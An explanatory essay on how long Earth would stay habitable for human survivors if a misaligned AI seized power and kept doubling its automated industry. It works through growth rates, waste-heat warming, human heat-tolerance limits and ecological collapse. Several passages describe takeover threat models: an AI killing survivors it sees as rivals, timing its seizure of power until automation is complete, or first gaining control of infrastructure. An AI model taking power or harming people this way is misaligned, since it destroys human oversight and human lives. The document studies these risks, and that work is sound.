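# How habitable Earth would remain for human survivors while a misaligned AI keeps expanding its industry

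## The scenario and the quantities it turns on

An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would reject. AI risk researchers worry that a misaligned system, or a group of them, could take power from humanity. They have written more about how the takeover itself might kill people than about what conditions on Earth would be like for survivors. An AI in control of the world would probably keep building mines, power plants, factories and computers. All of these give off heat, cover ground, or alter the air and water around them, and enough of them would make Earth unfit for people even if the AI never set out to harm anyone.

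The scenario assumes an AI that holds effective power and is indifferent to human survival. It keeps expanding its automated industry, meaning machines and plants that can build more of themselves without human labour. It does not hunt, feed or protect the survivors, the people still alive after the takeover but without control of the world's industry. No such AI exists today. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged the systems of its time unable to make humanity lose control.

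Some people would plausibly outlive a takeover. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, describes his team's search for ways an AI could exterminate humanity with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. The team found that this would be very hard, though not impossible, because people are so numerous and widely scattered. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of them would leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer adds that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. But the team studied deliberate attempts, and its findings do not apply to an industry thousands of times larger than today's that keeps growing after the attack.

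AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* addresses that gap. Remote communities might escape an AI's attention because they pose no threat to it, but they would still have to live with the side effects of an industry that grows until it runs out of matter and energy in the solar system. The page concludes that human life would eventually die out but doesn't say when, and for someone alive at the takeover, it matters a great deal whether Earth would become uninhabitable in ten years or ten thousand. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, also names industrial expansion as one of three main ways people would die after a takeover.

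*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how such deaths might happen. In its scenario, robots come to dominate the economy, and in region after region, solar panels on farmland become more profitable than crops. Pollution that harms people but not machines rises in some places. Machines kill some of the humans who resist, but most of the remaining population starves without anyone having intended it.

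### What the scenario assumes

The scenario assumes that the AI wants more energy and matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the usual reason to expect this in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People did not evolve to care about what lies a hundred metres underground, but they dig enormous pit mines because metal helps them get other things. Similarly, an AI that cared only about computation would still need chips, electricity and cooling. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, allows that an AI might instead dislike change or have no interest in fast expansion. Earth would then stay roughly as the takeover left it, and most of the dangers in the scenario would not arise. He also points out that if several AIs share power, some of them could start a rapid expansion on their own,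 unless the others reach an agreement with them not to expand or fight them.

In this scenario, neither survivors nor a rival AI can stop the AI. This matters because the state of the planet depends heavily on how large the industry gets before it stops growing. If the AI ran everything on nuclear reactors, then at a hundred times humanity's present power use they would release about 4 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface. At ten thousand times present use, they would release about 400 watts per square metre, well above what the planet absorbs from the Sun. If growth stalled early for internal reasons, the world would be warmer, but people might still be able to farm it.

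The shakiest assumption is that the AI does not see survivors as a threat. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that it would, because killing people looks easier than watching them forever in case they build a competing superintelligence. If he is right, the survivors die before the climate matters. According to AISafety.info, remote groups might seem harmless, but only as long as they do not start to rebuild civilisation. The workshops and power plants that would help survivors endure a worsening planet might therefore also lead the AI to see them as a threat.

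The case is different if the AI has even a slight wish to keep people alive. The debate is then about how much it would have to give up to spare Earth.

### Three grades of habitability

"Habitable" can mean anything from good farmland to a bunker with working pumps, so the word needs a grade attached.

- People can live and farm outdoors. Crops get enough light, warmth, water and clean soil to feed those who grow them.
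- People can live outdoors but not farm. They can breathe the air and, with clothing or shade, keep their body temperature within safe limits. Field crops fail, and food has to come from stores, from fishing while it lasts, or from plants and microbes raised indoors.
- People can live only in sealed shelters. The conditions outside would kill them, and machinery has to supply air, water, food and a bearable temperature.

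A planet on which no shelter could last, for instance because the AI is taking the ground apart, ranks below all three grades. The lowest of the three also matters to the dispute over an AI that cares slightly about humans, because a very small motive to keep them alive might produce a shelter and nothing more, with the oceans boiling outside, according to Redwood Research's notes.

Each grade applies to a particular place and time, because warming that made the tropics deadly could leave a polar coast fit for outdoor life. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) collects some thresholds for the whole planet from earlier research, measured as warming above today's average of about 15 °C. A rapid rise of 6 °C might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At 12 °C, heat stress could make large parts of the land uninhabitable for humans and other placental mammals. At around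 42 °C, Earth would enter a moist greenhouse, a state in which water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere and the planet slowly loses its water.

These figures fit the grades only loosely. Wild ecosystems differ from cropland, so 6 °C only roughly marks the end of dependable outdoor farming. At 12 °C, outdoor life itself fails across wide regions. Factors other than heat could also make Earth less habitable. Darkness would end farming without any warming, though people in thick clothes could still go outside, and poisonous air could drive everyone indoors even at a comfortable temperature.

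### Sunlight, waste heat and present energy use

Sunlight powers Earth's climate. At Earth's distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres, each square metre facing the Sun directly receives about 1,360 watts, according to NASA's *Climate and Earth’s Energy Budget*. The average over the whole surface is a quarter of that, 340 watts per square metre, because half the globe is always dark and sunlight reaches most of the other half at an angle.

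Albedo is the fraction of incoming sunlight that a surface or planet reflects. Earth's is about 0.3, mostly because of clouds and bright ground such as snow and ice. Replacing a pale surface with a dark one, for example by laying solar panels over desert sand, lowers the albedo and makes the planet absorb more heat. With an albedo of 0.3, Earth absorbs 238 watts per square metre. Over its surface of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, that comes to 1.2 × 10^17 watts, or 120 petawatts (a petawatt is 10^15 watts).

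The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports that world energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025. An exajoule is 10^18 joules, and 600 exajoules a year averages about 19 terawatts, or 20 in round numbers (a terawatt is 10^12 watts). Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much power from sunlight.

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as waste heat. An engine or power plant of efficiency η turns a fraction η of its energy into useful work and sheds the rest at once as heat. Most of the useful part also becomes heat, through friction in a motor or resistance in a chip. A planet can lose that heat only by radiating it to space. The rate of radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a planet with an extra source of heat warms until the outflow matches the inflow again. Balbi and Lingam compare today's waste heat, which averages 0.04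 watts per square metre, with the 2.7 watts from greenhouse gases that people have added to the air. Waste heat is therefore minor now and would become serious only if power use grew several hundredfold. Solar panels on the ground add less heat than other power sources, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway.

The largest quantity is the Sun's total output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which is 1,360 watts per square metre multiplied by the area of a sphere 150 million kilometres in radius. Earth intercepts one part in 2.2 billion of this, as Yudkowsky and Soares note in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from If Anyone Builds It. Nearly all the rest passes into space. A Dyson swarm, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, would capture some of the rest with a vast number of collectors orbiting the Sun. Collectors that passed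 between the Sun and Earth would block some of Earth's sunlight, and all of them would give off infrared radiation, some of which could reach the planet.

### What doubling does

Quantities this far apart look unreachable until growth compounds. If an industry's power use starts at P₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it is

P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/T).

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, twenty by about a million, and thirty by about a billion. The table shows how many doublings separate today's energy use from each larger quantity.

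| Quantity | Watts | Multiple of present use | Doublings from present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present human energy use | 2 × 10^13 | 1 | 0 |
| Sunlight Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10^17 | 6,000 | about 12.6 |
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 8,700 | about 13.1 |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10^26 | 19 trillion | about 44 |

Errors in the starting figures hardly matter on this scale. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, from the research group Forethought, estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures. That is half the table's multiple for absorbed sunlight, a difference of one doubling. An AI that began with a thousandth of the world's present industry would need ten doublings to match today's total. The doubling time matters far more. World energy supply grew by 1.7 percent in 2025. At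 that rate, it would double every 41 years and equal absorbed sunlight in about five centuries.

An automated industry could grow much faster than today's economy, and Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, attributes the difference to the supply of workers. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, because extra factories would stand idle without people to staff them. If industry can also manufacture its workers, most of its output can go into machines that build more machines. Binder estimates a doubling time of roughly a year with existing production methods, while Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* raises the possibility of doubling times as short as days or weeks.

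Compounding also makes a limit look further away than it is. An industry that used one-eighth of a resource would need only three doublings to use all of it, even though seven-eighths would still be left for everyone else. Survivors who judged their prospects by how much of the planet remained untouched would be far too optimistic.

### Five ways industry changes the planet

- Waste heat from reactors, fuel, or power sent down from space warms the surface.
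- Solar farms take cropland and wild land, and change how much sunlight Earth absorbs.
- Collectors in space cut off daylight, or heat the planet with infrared.
- Mining, water use and the harvesting of living matter remove soil, rivers and ecosystems, and eventually the ground itself.
- Industrial gases and dust change the air, both as something to breathe and as a blanket that holds heat.

Reducing one of these pressures tends to increase another. An AI that switched from reactors to ground-based solar power would add less heat to the surface for each watt it used, but it would need far more land. Moving the collectors into orbit around the Sun would free the land but could reduce the sunlight reaching Earth. Which limit the survivors reach first therefore depends on which energy source requires the fewest resources at each stage of the AI's growth.

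## How fast an automated industry could grow

Estimates of the doubling time for an industry that needs no workers range from a few days to about two years. The longer estimates are based on factories and machines much like today's, while the shorter ones depend on equipment that nobody has built yet.

### Why growth compounds without workers

Suppose an industry owns machines, buildings and power plants worth K. Each year, after replacing the materials it used and whatever wore out, it has goods worth k × K left over. If all those goods are new machines, buildings and power plants, the industry grows at the rate k and doubles every ln 2 / k years, or about 0.69 / k. If k is 0.5 per year, the industry doubles about every 1.4 years.

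A human economy can't keep growing exponentially just by building more factories, because it runs short of workers to operate them. When factories also make their own operators, the surplus available for reinvestment keeps growing in proportion to the capital, so growth is exponential.

An automated industry can reproduce itself as a whole, so no single robot has to copy itself. Forethought describes many factories that make parts for one another's machines and together can reproduce the whole collection. If the collection is incomplete, it still depends on outside supplies. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), a mathematical study of robot populations, starts with robots that exist only because human-run factories keep making them. Once robots do most of the production, their number may level off if each additional robot makes the next one harder to produce. Otherwise, their growth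 can accelerate until it meets some physical limit that the equations leave out.

### A first doubling in about a year

Davidson and Hadshar's May 2025 research note for Forethought divides the process into three stages. At first AI directs human labourers, for instance through phones that watch them work and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a gain of about tenfold from better individual work (roughly 2 times), better-run firms (3 times) and office workers moving into manual jobs (2 times). Robots then replace the labourers, and factories run themselves. Eventually nanotechnology, machines that build things on an atomic scale, takes over. An AI that seized power during the first stage would still need human labour, so it would have a practical reason to keep many people alive for a while.

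The note estimates the doubling time at the start of the robot stage in two ways. American manufacturing each year produces goods worth about half its physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Superhuman management might then raise productivity two- to fourfold and shorten the doubling time to a year or less.

The other estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. It works day and night at the pace of a very good labourer, so it does about $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar payback time of under six months. But a robot's price today covers only a small share of the cost of its factory, because that cost is spread over a decade of production. If the number of robots doubles every year, the industry has to keep paying for new factories up front. Davidson and Hadshar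 therefore lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

Growth would probably speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, starting from a doubling time of one year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three eighteen months, and the next three nine months. Twelve doublings would take about five and a half years, instead of twelve years at a constant growth rate. The estimate of one to five doublings is shaky because Forethought had no trustworthy cost data for robots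 and used cost curves from chemicals, energy and computer hardware.

The note bases its limit on doubling time, days or weeks, on how fast organisms reproduce. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build up to complex machinery. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations double in days under ideal conditions. Rats, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that industry might be able to double faster than organisms do, because evolution can't make a large sacrifice now to build infrastructure that would allow faster reproduction later.

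Animals are an imperfect guide, though. A fruit fly starts from sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, and it needs no smelters or power lines. Fruit flies show that complex things can copy themselves quickly when they have the right food, but they are weak evidence of how quickly an industry could turn rock into motors and chips.

### The fastest rate with existing methods

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) works the problem out in much more detail. Part 1 uses US input-output tables for 398 sectors, which record what each sector buys from every other one. A steel mill needs ore, coal and electricity, a machine factory needs steel, and the mill needs machines. Binder adds the equipment each sector holds and the speed at which it wears out, then looks for the fastest growth rate that all the sectors can sustain together. In matrix form, the condition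 is

x = A x + D x + g B x.

Here x lists the output of every sector. A gives the materials each sector uses up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the equipment it needs per unit of yearly output. The output left after A and D goes into new equipment, and g is the growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the mix of sectors that makes g as large as possible. In that mix, construction makes up 19.5 percent of output, compared with 4.7 percent today, and machinery makes up 17.1 percent, compared with 1.1 percent today.

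The table gives Part 1's results as doubling times, in years. Each row adds a cost to the ones above it.

| Costs included | Plants staffed around the clock, with normal stoppages | Plants that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Existing capital only, with free labour | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Poorer ores and a move away from fossil fuels | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Time to build and install equipment | 1.2 | 0.7 |
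| Some output goes to consumers | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Replacing workers costs little because a $30,000 robot doing $260,000 of work a year pays for itself in about six weeks. Fuel limits growth more than metal ores do. The growing economy consists largely of steel, and iron ore is plentiful, but quadrupling the economy would use up most of the world's oil. If all energy were supplied as electricity, plants staffed around the clock would double in about 1.4 years on nuclear power or 1.5 years on solar power with four hours of batteries. Four hours of storage would not carry a solar grid through the night, so growth on a dependable solar grid would be slower.

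Construction delays slow growth so much because materials in an unfinished factory produce nothing. In an industry that doubles every ten months, a factory that takes two years to build keeps its materials idle for more than two doublings. Part 1 allows an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for structures. That is fast but plausible, since Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build.

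The row for consumers probably doesn't apply to an indifferent AI, which has no households to supply. The figure for its industry would be closer to the 0.7 to 1.2 years in the row above, unless the AI put much of its output into things that don't help industry grow. For example, computers running calculations that it valued for their own sake would slow growth as consumer goods do.

Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows production methods to change, but only to ones people have already used. Factories without people need no offices or driver's cabs. Cheap machines that wear out quickly make more sense than durable ones when the industry will soon be several times larger. Some old methods also become attractive because they use more labor and less machinery, and robot workers are cheap. A 1947 steel mill, for example, needed more workers per tonne than a modern one but less machinery.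 Together these changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

Delays in bringing new capital into use reduce the growth rate by a larger proportion when growth is faster. If capital would grow at rate k without delays, and each new piece takes τ years to come into use, the actual rate g satisfies g = k × e^(−gτ). With k at 0.6 per year, a six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 1.5 years. With k at 2 per year, the same delay lengthens it from about four months to more than seven.

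The Part 3 figures are less reliable than those in Part 1. Some of the gain comes from lighter, shorter-lived equipment, and the limits on how far each kind of equipment could shrink are guesses by Anthropic's AI model Claude, unsupported by measurements. The agreement between Binder and Forethought on roughly a year is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the estimate based on factory capital, and both calculations draw on US government accounts. However, Binder repeated the calculation for 18 wealthy countries and found comparable rates, so the result doesn't depend on American industry.

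### The energy payback limit

New technology could speed growth up further, but a power source still takes energy to build. Its energy payback time is how long it must run to produce that much energy. Even if all of its output went into building more of the same, and nothing else limited construction, the power supply could grow at a rate of at most 1 divided by the payback time, so doubling would take at least 0.69 times the payback time.

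Large solar plants today take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them. Much of the material in a panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors, which is wasteful in an industry that doubles every few months. A panel designed to be made quickly could instead be a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, stapled to the ground and replaced after a year. Its light-absorbing layers would be half a micrometre thick and made of perovskites, crystals that work well in laboratory solar cells but manufacturers have not yet used at scale. Power at night would come from iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust.

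Suppose the panels stand 1,000 kilometres from the factories that use their electricity. For each watt of steady power delivered, making the panels takes about 0.15 megajoules (a megajoule is a million joules). The cables, converters and transmission lines take 0.57, and the batteries 0.17. The total is roughly 0.90 megajoules. One watt running for a day delivers 86,400 joules, or 0.0864 megajoules, so the payback time is

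0.90 / 0.0864 ≈ 10.4 days.

If nothing else limited growth, the power supply could double in about a week. But the smelters, trucks and assembly robots that build the grid also take energy to make. A slowly growing economy can spread that energy over decades of use, but when industry doubles in weeks, most machines are nearly new and have done little work. An aluminium smelting cell, for instance, has to run for about 16 days to use as much energy as went into building it. Adding up such figures for every step gives the time needed to recover the energy invested as 10.4 + 154g days, where g is the growth rate per day. Setting g × (10.4 + 154g) equal to 1 gives g ≈ 0.054, or a doubling time of 13 days.

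Time spent processing materials and building factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Other versions of the system, with or without batteries and with the factories near or far, double in between about ten days and a month, even with delays of up to twelve days each time materials move from one step to the next. Better chemistry wouldn't shorten these times much, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the energy that thermodynamics requires, and decades of effort have barely narrowed the gap.

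This limit applies to the power supply, and the rest of industry might grow more slowly. In an economy that uses today's production methods but has dropped offices and everything else that exists only for workers, making energy free would shorten the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. Steel and machine tools would then limit growth. Robots, vehicles and computer chips are even harder to judge, because their supply chains are long and no simple physical quantity sets the time needed to make them. A doubling time of ten days to a month is therefore better read as a minimum for this kind of solar technology than as a forecast for a whole industry.

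Alternatively, an engineer who commented on Part 3 suggested building the industry at one-fifth scale and switching to full-sized goods later. Many machines run faster when they are smaller, so the smaller industry might double in about five weeks. He noted that ovens and electric motors don't speed up in this way. Other factors change with size at different rates, which makes his figure hard to check.

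### Tasks that resist automation

The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that automation speeds up growth slowly because of "weak links", essential tasks that still depend on people. Even when machines do most of the work and improve quickly, output can rise only as fast as the remaining human work allows. In a model of this kind fitted to past growth, automation raises output by only 4 percent by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060, though growth eventually explodes.

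*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a formal version of this objection for physical work. It treats a task as a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of doing a little more of it, also grows without limit. The paper shows that with unlimited computing power, human labour would still persist if at least one essential physical task were infinitely costly to automate. That condition is strong, because human hands are physical devices too, and it is hard to name a job in a mine or a steelworks that no machine could do at any price. With limited computing power, a large but finite cost would be enough for human labour to persist, which makes the objection more plausible for the early years.

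Binder replies that people freed from other jobs could do the tasks that machines can't. If one task in twenty still needed humans, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, and by then AI would probably have automated the remaining tasks. This argument is weaker after a takeover, because survivors hiding from an AI would not work for it, and a single missing skill could stall the industry at whatever size it had reached. An AI that foresaw the problem could wait to seize power until machines could do every task, or keep some people working.

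Chip production is the most specific worry raised in the forum discussion of the series. Chip factories are complex and slow to build, and some of their equipment, such as the machines that print the finest circuits, might be very hard to make in large numbers. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital a growing industry needs and that building more factories could make up for long lead times. He conceded that he had not studied the question in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector. His figures assume that a machine worker needs about as much computing power as a human brain. If it needed a thousand times more, he expects that growth would be much slower until the technology improved.

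Other common limits on growth would matter much less after a takeover. An AI expanding for its own purposes would need no customers, so it would not matter whether anyone would buy so many goods, as one reader of the series doubted. Regulation and slow adoption by cautious firms would disappear along with the governments and owners behind them. Another reader, reposting Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that the analyses show such growth is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That objection is fair for the human economy, but an AI that already had complete automation and wanted to expand would meet the conditions on which the estimates depend. The remaining doubt would be about the physical bottlenecks.

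### From today's industry to one that copies itself

In August 2026, Binder described language models that could operate robot arms and fly drones, and robots that had learned from recordings of human operators to fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The Chinese company Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Making such robots still depends on people to run the mines, chip plants and machine shops. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows twelve indicators of explosive growth, reports no decisive evidence of it so far.

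Even with capable robots, an economy built to serve consumers would need years to shift to making machines. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this shift for the United States. Machinery and metals could double within months because they start from a small base. Electricity and other utilities would be slowest because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of equipment. With plants running around the clock and realistic construction delays, utilities would take about four years to double after full automation, and about two more to double again. The model has more than 20 million robots in use by the fourth year. This is broadly consistent with a separate study of robot parts by the research group Epoch AI, which considered it plausible that 5 to 15 million humanoids a year could be produced by 2030 if demand surged.

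Part 2 also assumes that people's consumption never falls below its present level, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to maintain that level. Binder found that scrapping existing buildings and equipment for reuse would save a few months at most, partly because people need most of them and partly because factories have little use for houses. People's needs wouldn't restrain the AI. It could start faster by taking the electricity, fuel and trucks that now supply towns, and many survivors would feel that loss long before the climate changed.

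A violent takeover might leave the AI with much less than today's industry, which would delay its growth without reducing the eventual speed. If a fraction f of industry survived, including some of every kind of industrial plant, returning to the present level would take log₂(1/f) doublings. At 1.2 years per doubling, losing half would set the AI back 1.2 years, losing 90 percent about 4 years, and losing 99 percent about 8. A simple model in Part 2 behaves similarly. Total output doubles in about five years if 13 percent of the economy's yearly output goes into building a self-copying sector, and in about twelve years if only 0.1 percent does.

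The delay could be much longer if the damage were uneven. An AI with half the world's steelworks but no working chip plants would have to rebuild chip production from the remaining machines and spare parts. Until it succeeded, it could not replace the computers that ran everything else. A quiet takeover would avoid this problem. Forethought notes that many routes to an AI takeover involve the AI first gaining control of new physical infrastructure, in which case it might begin with more automated industry than exists today.

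## Waste heat and the temperature of the surface

An industry that runs on reactors and keeps doubling will eventually warm the planet with its waste heat, even if it emits no carbon dioxide. A short calculation relates the industry's power use to the surface temperature that survivors would have to live with.

### From power to temperature

For an average square metre of surface, Balbi and Lingam write the balance between heat taken in and heat radiated as

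(S/4)(1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴.

S is the sunlight arriving above the atmosphere and A is the albedo, so the first term is absorbed sunlight, 238 watts per square metre. Q is waste heat. On the right, σT⁴ is the heat that a surface at absolute temperature T radiates, with σ a physical constant. The factor τ is the share of that heat which in effect gets past the greenhouse gases to space, about 0.61 today. Without waste heat, the surface settles at T₀ = 288 kelvins, or 15 °C. Dividing the balance with waste heat by the balance without it makes τ drop out and leaves

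ΔT = T₀ [(1 + P/P_abs)^(1/4) − 1],

where P is the industry's power use and P_abs is all the sunlight Earth absorbs, 121 petawatts.

A warming of 12 °C would raise the surface temperature from 288 to 300 kelvins, or by 4.2 percent. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, the planet would then shed 17.7 percent more heat. To maintain that temperature, industry would have to release 21.5 petawatts, or 17.7 percent of the heat Earth absorbs from the Sun.

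| Warming above today | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Power use by the formula (petawatts) | Multiple of present use | Power use allowing for feedbacks (petawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 3.3 | 1.7 | 85 | 0.6–0.85 |
| 6 °C | 20 | 10.4 | 520 | 3.5–5 |
| 12 °C | 42 | 21.5 | 1,100 | 7–11 |
| 42 °C | 172 | 88 | 4,400 | below 88, but hard to estimate |

Today's waste heat warms the globe by about a hundredth of a degree. The formula applies in full to energy that would otherwise have stayed in fuel and to power beamed from space. Ground-based solar power warms the planet less.

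Fuel might run out before the planet got hot. The world's remaining coal, oil, gas and mineable uranium, as listed in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026), hold about 6.4 × 10^23 joules, enough to run a 10-petawatt industry for about two years. Breeder reactors, which turn ordinary uranium into fuel, would stretch the supply, especially if the AI could extract uranium from seawater. Fusion using deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in the oceans, could supply 10 petawatts for tens of millions of years. So the upper rows of the table describe an AI that has mastered fusion or breeder reactors, or that sends power down from orbit.

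### Why the real warming would be larger

τ drops out of the formula only if the atmosphere stays the same as the planet warms, but the atmosphere would change. Air holds about 7 percent more water vapour for each degree of warming, and water vapour is a greenhouse gas, so τ falls. Melting snow and ice uncover darker ground and sea, so the albedo falls too. These feedbacks occur whatever causes the warming, and Balbi and Lingam accept that leaving out such changes makes their calculated temperatures too low.

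Research on carbon dioxide gives a rough correction for feedbacks. In *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, Sherwood and Huber (2010) quote an eventual warming of 1.9 to 4.5 °C for each doubling of the gas. A doubling traps a little under 4 watts per square metre, so a middle value of 3 °C means about 0.8 °C per watt. The formula gives 0.3 °C per watt for small amounts of heat. Feedbacks would therefore make the warming roughly two to three times larger, and the last column of the table divides the formula's power figures by that factor. The full range of warming quoted would allow a factor of about 1.6 to nearly 4.

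Balbi and Lingam offer one check that supports the formula. For 1.2 watts per square metre of waste heat over the continental United States and western Europe, it predicts 0.36 °C of warming, while a detailed climate simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C there, which they call good agreement. But wind carries heat from a heated region to the rest of the world, so the warming within that region is a poor guide to what would happen if the whole planet were heated.

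The correction is least reliable at 42 °C, because feedbacks measured near today's climate may grow much stronger in a far hotter and wetter one. Dividing the power figure by two or three might still leave it too high.

### When people can no longer shed heat

A resting body produces about 100 watts of heat and has to pass all of it to its surroundings. In hot air it relies on evaporating sweat, which works less well as humidity rises. The wet-bulb temperature, measured by a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth in moving air, reflects both heat and humidity. Skin must stay at about 35 °C or below for heat to flow out of a body whose core is at 37 °C. Sherwood and Huber therefore argued that people could not survive for long at wet-bulb temperatures above 35 °C. Shade, water and a fan would not help, because evaporation cannot cool skin below the wet-bulb temperature.

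In the study's weather records, for 1999 to 2008, the wet-bulb temperature never passed 31 °C anywhere, and its yearly peak in a typical place was 26 or 27 °C. In the study's climate model, these peaks rose by 0.75 °C for every degree of global warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than the rest of the planet. The worst places are about 5 °C below the limit and would reach it with global warming of around 7 °C. Typical places are about 8.5 °C below it. With warming of 11 to 12 °C, most of the places where people now live would reach the limit every year. Nights would bring little relief, since the wet-bulb temperature in such heatwaves usually drops by only 2 or 3 °C after dark.

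The 35 °C limit is generous because it assumes someone naked, drenched and resting in the shade in a gale. Vecellio, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Greatly enhanced risk to humans...*, used results from laboratory tests on healthy young adults who were barely exerting themselves. The volunteers' core temperature began to climb steadily at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6 °C in humid air, and at lower wet-bulb temperatures in hotter, drier air. This climb isn't immediately fatal, but about six hours of it raises the risk of serious illness or death.

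Later work broadly supports a limit below 35 °C without settling on one number. According to the University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance*, researchers kept 12 volunteers at 42 °C and 57 percent humidity for up to nine hours. Their core temperatures rose without levelling off, and many could not finish. Grist reported that the study confirmed a threshold of 26 to 31 °C. But the long exposure corresponds to a wet-bulb temperature of about 34 °C, so by itself it shows only that a limit of 35 °C is too high. *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity* (Xu, Rioux and colleagues, 2024) modelled six hours of minimal activity and got limits from about 33 °C in very humid air down to 21 °C in very hot, dry air. The limits vary partly because they depend on airflow, clothing and activity as well as the weather, according to *Homeothermy,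 microclimate and heat tolerance*. Laboratory tests in *Heat stress vulnerability and critical environmental limits for older adults* found that older people reach their limit sooner.

Under the lower limit, a much smaller industry would cause dangerous heat. Vecellio and colleagues project that at 4 °C above preindustrial temperatures, 2.7 billion people would face at least a week's worth of such daytime heat each year, and the port of Al Hudaydah in Yemen would have about 2,400 hours of it. That climate is a little under 3 °C warmer than today's. With feedbacks, an industry of about 2 petawatts, a hundred times present energy use, could eventually produce it. More recent climate models also reach the old 35 °C limit with less warming. According to *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat*, parts of the Persian Gulf and South Asia occasionally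 pass it in these models at 3 to 4 °C of warming.

Survivors would be few and could move, so the heat in today's cities would matter less to them than whether any cool land is left. At 6 °C of warming, plenty would remain at high latitudes and on high ground. By about 10 °C, though, the model that Sherwood and Huber used gives even Siberia higher peak wet-bulb temperatures than anywhere in today's tropics. If the laboratory limit is right, people resting outdoors in a Siberian heatwave would sometimes be unable to shed their body heat. They could still live there for most of the year, but they would need cooled rooms on the worst days, when a power failure could kill them.

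At 42 °C of warming, the average surface temperature would be 57 °C, and people could live almost nowhere outside sealed, cooled shelters. In models, a moist greenhouse begins at roughly this temperature: sunlight splits water vapour high in the atmosphere, and the hydrogen escapes to space. Balbi and Lingam give the threshold as 330 ± 10 kelvins, which corresponds to 64 to 114 petawatts of waste heat in their formula. Losing an ocean this way would take many millions of years, so the danger to survivors would be the heat itself.

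### What happens to food

The 6 °C threshold comes from ecology. *Co-extinctions annihilate planetary life during extreme environmental change* (Strona and Bradshaw, 2018) simulated 2,000 Earths with land species arranged in food webs, then slowly heated or cooled each planet until everything on it was dead. In one version, a species died out only when the temperature left its tolerance range. In the other, it could also die out because it had lost what it ate. These co-extinctions made the collapse of diversity up to ten times worse.

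Plants, at the bottom of the food web, disappeared while many animals could still have survived the heat. The plants in the data had a median upper temperature limit of about 24 °C, compared with 35 °C for the animals. GBIF's summary, *Ten degree change sufficient for total annihilation of life on Earth*, reports that 10 °C of warming wiped out more than 60 percent of species through heat alone, and all of them when co-extinctions were included.

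The last result can't be right for the real Earth at every speed of warming. About 50 million years ago the planet was perhaps 10 °C warmer than now, as Sherwood and Huber note, and mammals lived on it, but life had a very long time to adjust to that climate. *Thresholds of temperature change for mass extinctions* (Song, Kemp and colleagues, 2021) links the major extinctions in the marine fossil record to temperature changes of more than 5.2 °C at rates above 10 °C per million years. An industry that warmed the planet by 6 °C in a decade would do so at about 60,000 times that rate. Fossils can't show what happens at such speeds, but there is little reason to expect wild ecosystems to cope.

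Waste heat might still be less destructive than the same warming from carbon dioxide. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, a review by Raia, Castiglione and colleagues (2026), finds that ancient hot periods repeatedly combined warming with ocean acidification and oxygen loss. Heat from reactors would warm the sea and drive out oxygen, but it would not acidify the water.

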